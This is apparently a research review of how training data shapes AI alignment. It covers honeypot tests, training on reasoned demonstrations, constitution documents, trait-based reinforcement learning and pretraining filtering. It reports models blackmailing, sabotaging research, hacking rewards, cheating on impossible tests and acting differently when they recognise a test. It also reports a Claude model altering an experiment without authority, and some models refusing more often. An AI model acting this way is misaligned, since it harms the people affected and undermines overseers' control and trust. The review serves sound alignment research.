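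The team calls such a scenario a honeypot, because it offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Their main measure is the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypots: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They also use an automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour, and questions about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude and the reasons for them (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

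Most of the experiments involved further training Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it.

### Ten thousand correct refusals

The team first tried the obvious remedy of training on situations like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The model responded to each one, and a second model discarded every response in which the assistant chose the unethical option. This left about 10,000 transcripts, totalling 30 million tokens. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on them lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%.

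Selecting transcripts with a preference model, or reward model, worked even worse. Anthropic used the same model in Claude's ordinary training. The researchers think it was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations, as Claude itself was at the time.

Next they changed how the model wrote its responses by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, firmly oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The team deleted this paragraph before training and again kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved correctly. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%.

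In two sample responses, the AI behaves correctly, but it devotes much more of the response to why in the one with the added paragraph. In the response without the paragraph, an AI that inspects fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival product. It goes through its goals, the rival's safety record and the coming performance test, then declines in a sentence that mentions its integrity. In the response with the paragraph, an AI considers altering performance data that will decide its future. It calls this falsification, notes that the comparison is unfair to it, and plans to raise the unfairness openly through the proper channels.

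The number of examples doesn't explain the gain, since the results were similar when the team cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. The model's extended thinking was off in all of these datasets, so the "reasoning" here is the explanation a user would see, not a private trace.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Even the better transcripts closely resembled the test. The team wanted data that looked quite different, so that any improvement would have to come from generalisation. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant only advises them, giving a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution.

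In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to shut off without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and recent attacks have moved faster than staff could approve responses. The assistant declines to name a new figure because the people who know the grid should weigh that risk together. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests letting the software take only easily reversible steps alone, and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without giving the software more authority.

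To produce such transcripts, Claude went through six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into small sections.
2. Invent scenarios that bear on each section.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and rewrite that message to make it more realistic.
5. Write a response, with a system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
6. Reread the whole transcript next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

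The researchers used Sonnet 4 for this work rather than the more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Correct conduct in test-like dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
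| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | | 19% |

A model trained on three million tokens of advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens that closely imitated them. It also did better on the broader automated assessment, with the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour. Skipping the final rewrite removed nearly all the benefit.

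### Why training on the test situation is risky

A test is informative only while it represents situations the developer hasn't trained the model for. Suppose a model misbehaves 22% of the time in each of 100 kinds of dilemma, and a developer can test only three. Training on close copies of those three might cut the measured rate to 1% while leaving the other 97 unchanged. The true average would still be about 21%, but the test would no longer show it.

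Kutasov and colleagues found that training on imitation honeypots reduced misalignment on the honeypots but not on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

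The researchers think training directly on a test can make sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They object to it in this case because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem.

### What the first filter missed

The filter on the first dataset checked only behavior, so it could not distinguish a bare refusal from one with good reasons. In the reasoning experiments, traces with wrong final answers were nearly as useful as correct ones. In both cases, checking only the outcome missed much of what made a demonstration useful.

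Judged quality was still relevant. Step 6 is itself a judgment of quality, in which a careful reader compares the response with a written standard and improves it. An expert would probably prefer the rewritten advice to the original, although the team didn't ask any experts to rate them. The preference model also judged quality, but by a general standard that suited these dilemmas badly. The criterion made the difference, and the useful one was how well the response reasoned from the principles in the constitution.

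The experiments don't quite prove that the reasons caused the improvement. A system prompt that asks for ethical reflection may also change a response's length, its tone, and what the assistant does after it refuses. The final rewrite could have corrected bad advice as well as thin explanations. Step 5 had already used a system prompt much like the one that worked so well for the imitation honeypots, but by itself it achieved almost nothing in the advice data. A small dataset so unlike the test may need better responses to have any effect, but the team didn't test this.

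The system prompts also included one that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which an editor would almost certainly remove. The team reports that placing it before well-behaved responses during training reduced misbehaviour further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even under instructions that encouraged misbehaviour.

### Why correct conduct leaves the reasons open

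A demonstration of an assistant refusing to commit blackmail is consistent with many motives. The assistant might care about the victim, respect its employer's decision, expect to be caught, or have learned only that this kind of email calls for a refusal. These motives lead to different behaviour in other situations.

Bayes' rule shows why more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Let $A$ and $B$ be two values that a model might learn, and $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ the demonstrations. The odds of $A$ against $B$ after training are

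$$\frac{P(A\mid d_1,d_2,\ldots)}{P(B\mid d_1,d_2,\ldots)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_i\frac{P(d_i\mid A)}{P(d_i\mid B)}$$

If both values predict every demonstration equally well, each factor in the product is 1 and the odds don't change. This rule describes neural networks only loosely, but it suggests two remedies. A developer can change the starting odds or add examples that one value predicts better than the other.

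Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried the first remedy in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave, much like Claude's constitution. Before fine-tuning models on demonstrations, the team trained them on varied synthetic documents that discussed the spec and the reasons behind it.

In their first experiment, the demonstrations were chats in which the assistant stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These choices could reflect a preference for affordable things or for American culture. The team wrote one spec that explained the choices by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

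The first model went on to prefer affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these topics had appeared in the cheese chats. Models trained on the documents but not the chats showed the values less strongly, so the demonstrations also had an effect.

A calculation with made-up numbers compares the two remedies. Suppose reading about affordability makes that value nine times as likely as the pro-American one, and reading about American culture does the reverse. The last column adds a choice of a cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one. A model that values affordability would make that choice 90% of the time, and a pro-American model would make it 10% of the time.

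| Documents read first | Odds of affordability at the start | After 1,000 choices that fit both values | After one choice that fits only affordability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| About affordability | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| About American culture | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 |

Here one well-chosen example changes the odds as much as a whole collection of documents, while a thousand others leave them unchanged. A reviewer who checked each choice against the affordability spec would have approved all 1,001. Explaining a choice can have the same effect as the well-chosen example, because an assistant that says it picked the cream cheese for its price rules out the other motive. That may be why transcripts with reasons worked better for Kutasov's team.

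Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, arguing that many of the new examples in OpenAI's spec have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases.

### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues then tested their method on self-preservation. They wrote a spec that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each demonstration was a single question and answer, but in the test a model works as a company's email agent. It discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

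For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on demonstrations that included a chain of reasoning about the spec, without training them on documents first. This is the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method. The figures are rates of misbehaviour for two open models with 32 billion parameters each.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
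| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Combining documents and demonstrations worked far better than using either alone. Including reasoning in the demonstrations helped Sonnet 4 a great deal but was not enough to make Qwen2.5 behave well, which limits what one can conclude from the Claude results.

With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a given level. Qwen3 needed a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and a tenth as many when they did. These figures don't count the documents themselves, and each point in the comparison comes from a single training run. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Documents may therefore matter less to a developer who can do a lot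 of fine-tuning on reasoning, though a harder test might still show a difference.

The team also asked whether a spec should explain its rules or simply add more detail. They made three specs from five core rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations, and the third added more specific subrules until it was as long as the second. With equal amounts of training data, both longer specs reduced misbehaviour. Explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this fell from 20% with only the rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, which rarely did this, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

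These results support giving reasons, but they don't show that detailed rules are useless. Both large developers now say they want models to understand more than rules. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover.

### Documents about the constitution, and stories

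Kutasov's team had another reason to train on documents. Almost all safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when the model acted as an email agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

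They first tried to change these expectations with fiction. They asked a base model for stories about an AI that lives up to the constitution, without asking for anything like the honeypots. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat data, reduced misbehaviour compared with training on the chat data alone. They then built a much larger collection that also included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on this collection, with an emphasis on stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those for Sonnet 4 in the earlier table, because they cover only blackmail and the model had much less safety training to begin with.

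The most effective documents either resembled ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. The team asked for a range of tones in these documents, including criticism of the constitution. A reviewer looking for material that promotes good values might well have removed the critical ones. But the team didn't measure what the critical documents contributed. It also required any words attributed to Claude to agree with the constitution, and used a final filter to remove documents that scored poorly for consistency with it.

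To compare documents with chats, the researchers turned each document into a user's question and an answer with nearly the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up facts about it less often, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats mostly teach it how the assistant talks. A model trained on chats full of unfamiliar claims might learn that the assistant invents answers.

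A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Among the models trained on documents, those that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they learned more than the wording. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted these methods to their model Gemini 3 Flash, and their early attempts produced models that could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

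Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled criticism of itself or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers wanted to show what a character thinks while making good decisions, which a transcript of actions can't show. They don't know whether this psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

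### Whether the effect survives later training

Teaching a model values is of little use if the next stage of training removes them, so Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning. Three of the versions had already trained on constitutional documents. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in behaving admirably.

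This reinforcement learning also aimed to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to undo the earlier training. In other studies, the effects of earlier training did not last as well. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents meant to teach compassion for animals lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that stories about well-behaved AIs made little difference to results on realistic tests after the models were trained on mathematics and code.

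Variety in the reinforcement learning also matters. Kutasov's team added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to their usual harmful requests. The tools were useless for the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same, but the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. It probably learned from the added tools that its values also apply when it has tools, though a reviewer would see them as clutter.

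### Rewarding good traits without demonstrating them

OpenAI achieved similarly broad improvements without using demonstrations or documents about values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier really exists, and the criteria reward a plain retraction and penalise invented references.

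During reinforcement learning, the model received rewards for meeting the criteria. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mixture. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual mixture alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

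Training the model only on conversations about health, which taught it to be careful and honest about medicine, still improved its results on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One set of tests gives a model impossible programming tasks, which it can pass only by cheating. After the training, the model didn't cheat in 40% of cases, up from 14%.

In one control, the researchers kept the same prompts but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The gain therefore depended on what the grader counted as a good response. Kutasov's team had found a similar result when they left out the final rewrite.

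Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13% to 24% of requests in the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday requests. But the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only cases where neither model refused. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data as well, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. The results on real data make it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise artificial tests.

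These results show that a model can generalise good behaviour widely without reading documents that explain the reasons for it. They don't show that reasons are unnecessary, because the criteria described general traits instead of particular actions, and one of those traits was that the model explains its thinking clearly. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model with the same tests.

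In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but saw much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that newer models had less room to improve, and that the replication's synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach those models anything. If so, the usefulness of data about values depends on what the model already does well, as it did for web text and reasoning traces.

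### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the detailed comparisons of demonstrations come from Anthropic's work on its small and mid-sized models. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the closest thing to an independent check on a large developer's model. Chats that demonstrated good traits improved Gemini on all four tests of unfamiliar situations. Training on documents first helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. The researchers consider critiquing and rewriting the examples the most important stage and recommend spending the most on it. Their advice agrees with the result for step 6, but it rests more on experience than on controlled experiments.

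The tests also cover only a small part of what a model might do. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered an experiment it objected to in 8 of 20 runs of a new simulated scenario. It had no authority to do so, though it told the team each time. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by looking for failures in that model, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The result does show that a model can score perfectly on one set of dilemmas and still take unauthorised action in another.

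A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that, in the original experiments, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Models that finished pretraining after Anthropic published the blackmail scenario may have been trained on descriptions of it.

Kutasov and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses. They don't fully understand why documents work better than chats, or why reinforcement learning improved a model's recall of the constitution without improving its answers to open-ended questions about values. A more direct test of their main explanation would change only the reasons each assistant gives and keep the actions, tone and length the same.

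## Is it better to remove bad text or to add good text?

Demonstrations reach a model late, after it has been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens that nobody wrote to teach it values. Since a language model learns to continue text like its training text, one obvious way to make it behave well is to clean that text before training starts. Cleaning does reduce the toxicity of what a model writes straight after pretraining. In experiments by Coalson and colleagues, replacing flagged documents and penalising toxic words during training each lowered toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages before training also lowered it substantially, with a negligible effect on other tasks, though the rewriting sometimes weakened sarcasm and emotional force.

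But most people use models only after fine-tuning and preference training. Text that makes the pretrained model worse could still improve the model that comes out of those later stages.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points but kept the amount of C4 at about 20 billion tokens, so every model trained on the same amount of clean text.

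To find out how the models represented toxicity, the team trained a probe on each attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict from the model's internal activations whether a passage is toxic. It works well when the model represents toxicity in a form that is easy to separate from other concepts. Average accuracy was only about one point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none, but the 25% model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate. The main method for suppressing toxicity works through those heads.

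The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so an entanglement of 0 means the concept is independent of the rest and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. Suppose a developer pushes the activations 2 units away from toxicity, and toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with frank medical language. The activations also move 1.6 units along the medical direction, which could damage the model's answers about medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, they would move only 0.6 units along it. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, the team found that a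 rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. Toxicity may be a rare feature of this kind in a carefully filtered corpus.

They then tried to suppress toxicity in the finished models. Steering shifts the activations of the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares steering with DPO, the preference-training method, on two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100.

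| Training text and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
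| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering or DPO, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, and its loss was almost the same. The strong-steering results make it look somewhat better than it is, because its loss rose much more than the clean model's.

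Beyond about 10%, adding more toxic text raised toxicity after steering, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, 15% worked about as well as 10%, and 20% was worse. With supervised fine-tuning, a 10% share lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6. The best share probably depends on the size of the model and the corpus, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. The approach also relies on someone applying the treatment, since the untreated model is more toxic than the clean one.

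### What a model misses when it reads only safe text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with harmful requests. The team scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken earlier safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

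| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The safest text, plus rewritten text with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the difficult subjects and explained them. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and how racism led to it. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it had never learned to recognise or respond to harm.

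The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest, and discarding all text that scores above 0 removes useful information along with the harmful content. The later gains are larger, but the refusals closely resemble the behaviour that the test measures. The team also added each kind of text on top of the last, so the figures don't show the effect of adding only moral lessons.

Timing also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on such material from the start of pretraining with models that first trained only on safe text for 20% or 60% of it. The later starts often produced the most robust models after harmless fine-tuning, although earlier starts gave a cleaner internal separation between safe and harmful text. So a cleaner separation of the kind Li and colleagues measured with probes doesn't always mean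 more robust behaviour.

### Stories about AIs that behave well or badly

Some web text is also about AI, and Kutasov's team suspected that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each.

One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used lists of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AIs facing a high-stakes choice, and the AIs took the wrong action in one version's documents and the right action in the other's.

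The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The team based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of them and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
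|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the first model, at 45%, only slightly preferred the right action, and the third, at 51%, didn't prefer it at all. The rise between them is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model prefer misbehaviour, especially since the held-out scenarios showed no such rise. The improvement after removing discussion of AI is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm. Adding good documents helped far more than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones.

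The good documents often described an AI that considered the misaligned action and explained why it chose otherwise, so a filter that looked for mentions of deception might well have removed them. The model trained on filtered text had read almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high.

The difference lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Timing mattered little. Adding good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training gave a final misalignment rate of 15.2%, against 13.2% for adding them throughout. Models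 trained on the good documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

### What remained after reasoning training

OpenAI tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

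On the multiple-choice scenarios, the models trained on good documents did best and those trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out scenarios.

The order did not hold in seven tests of chat responses. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs both scored at least as high on every test as the model trained on neither, and they scored about equally on five. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a set of difficult questions about human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, including impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

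The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that both sets of documents make the possibility of misbehaviour more salient to the model, which could help it learn good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. This resembles the proposed benefit of toxic text. It also implies that a document's subject could matter more than whether the AI in it behaves well. There may also have been too little text, though Tice and colleagues had seen large effects in a smaller model from 500 million tokens. A model trained on many documents about AI safety might also be better at detecting when it is being tested. Geodesic Research, the group behind the original experiment, now says the method is not a universal solution once a model goes through the kind of post-training that large developers use.

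Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that a little contrary data can overcome what a model learned from documents. Their models chose ships for trading voyages. They first trained one model, with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices that fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, as the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues would suggest. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit over the charter lowered this to 13%, yet the model still endorsed the charter when asked.

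Adding more text, up to a billion tokens, didn't remove this sensitivity. A developer in that position would gain more from finding and removing 164 bad examples than from generating another hundred million tokens of good documents. The documents did help somewhat with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in the same model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

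It is also hard to break an association the model already has by adding documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to expose faulty tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably. But when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on programming tests, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning prevented most of this misalignment. Documents did steer the model when they linked reward hacking to ethical views that it didn't already associate with cheating.

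### Which sentences carry a stance

A developer who adds documents also has to decide how they should be written. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, with the passages in each pair differing in one of ten features of style. For example, sensors might have "conclusively confirmed" a trapped animal in one passage, while preliminary data suggested one in the other. They fine-tuned two models on sets of 100 passages, with five runs for each set.

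They then gave each model 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. Both answers acknowledged the animals' welfare in nearly the same words, but only one sided with the animals. A model's score is the average log-probability per token of that answer minus that of the other. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion |
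|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediate events | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

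The tenth feature, writing in the first person, had no significant effect on either model. A difference of 0.192 makes the pro-animal answer about 21% more probable per token, relative to the other answer.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models learn a position from text that asserts it, and that text describing a scene teaches them only about the scene. Research on human readers points partly the other way, since a concrete story tends to persuade people more than a direct argument does, but narrative structure helped the models too. The finding also makes judged quality a doubtful guide to what models learn from, because many editors would prefer careful qualification and vivid detail to a paragraph of moral verdicts.

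The study is too small to support a general rule for writing training data. Each set of 100 passages came to about 14,000 characters, and certainty had almost no effect on the larger model. Both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any training. Most training sets lowered the smaller model's score. It fell from 0.774 to 0.688 with confident passages and to 0.496 with tentative ones, so confidence mainly made the drop smaller. Unhedged passages from a different set of pairs raised the score to 0.805, which suggests that details of the wording other than its assertiveness also mattered.

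Less direct writing has also worked. The documents in *Alignment midtraining for animals* presented animal welfare as something competent institutions routinely consider, without telling the reader to care about animals. A model trained on them scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The document-trained model saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the style of writing may not explain the gap, but the result does show that documents can teach a model a value without an explicit moral command.

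### Good documents with a bad pattern

Google DeepMind's trials with Gemini 3 Flash show that adding good text can go wrong even when each example looks fine. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the researchers generated examples of it doing so. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". If nearly every example calls for a trait, the model can predict the text just as well by always showing the trait as by learning when it is appropriate.

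Their early documents had a similar fault. In many of them, somebody criticised Gemini for an action and then suddenly realised it had been right. The researchers suspect that this repeated plot sent a confused message, and they later banned it along with text that read like corporate propaganda. They also came to prefer a fuller description of the desired character over a short list of traits. The fuller description included how to weigh traits against each other and when not to apply them. They didn't test these changes separately.

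The team looked for such patterns by having a language model read batches of examples and list recurring features, then merging the lists and counting each feature across a larger sample. In one test they removed every example that opened with emotional validation, expecting the retrained model to be less willing to endorse a user's delusions. The share of its responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on delusions barely changed. A model can therefore learn a visible habit from the data without that habit affecting the behaviour that worried the developer.

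### Where removing text works

Removal has worked most clearly on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and repeated some of the remaining text to fill the gap. A milder version used a classifier to check flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

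When the filtered models had to judge separately each possible answer to a question about the removed topics, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those topics. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

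In this case, adding text was not a substitute for filtering. The researchers also generated false versions of the scientific documents to try to make the correct facts even harder to learn. These brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

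O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why removing text affects a model's knowledge and conduct differently. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, and a model that hasn't read that part can't easily reconstruct it. Being rude, or agreeing to help with a crime, requires no precise information, so a model can do either with what it learns from ordinary text. Removing the worst examples of bad conduct therefore leaves the model able to behave badly, and may also remove what it needs to recognise and avoid such conduct.

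The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, but this is still a hypothesis. In its favour, O'Brien's team tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. However, removing discussion of AI did improve models' behaviour in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, so the distinction can't be absolute.

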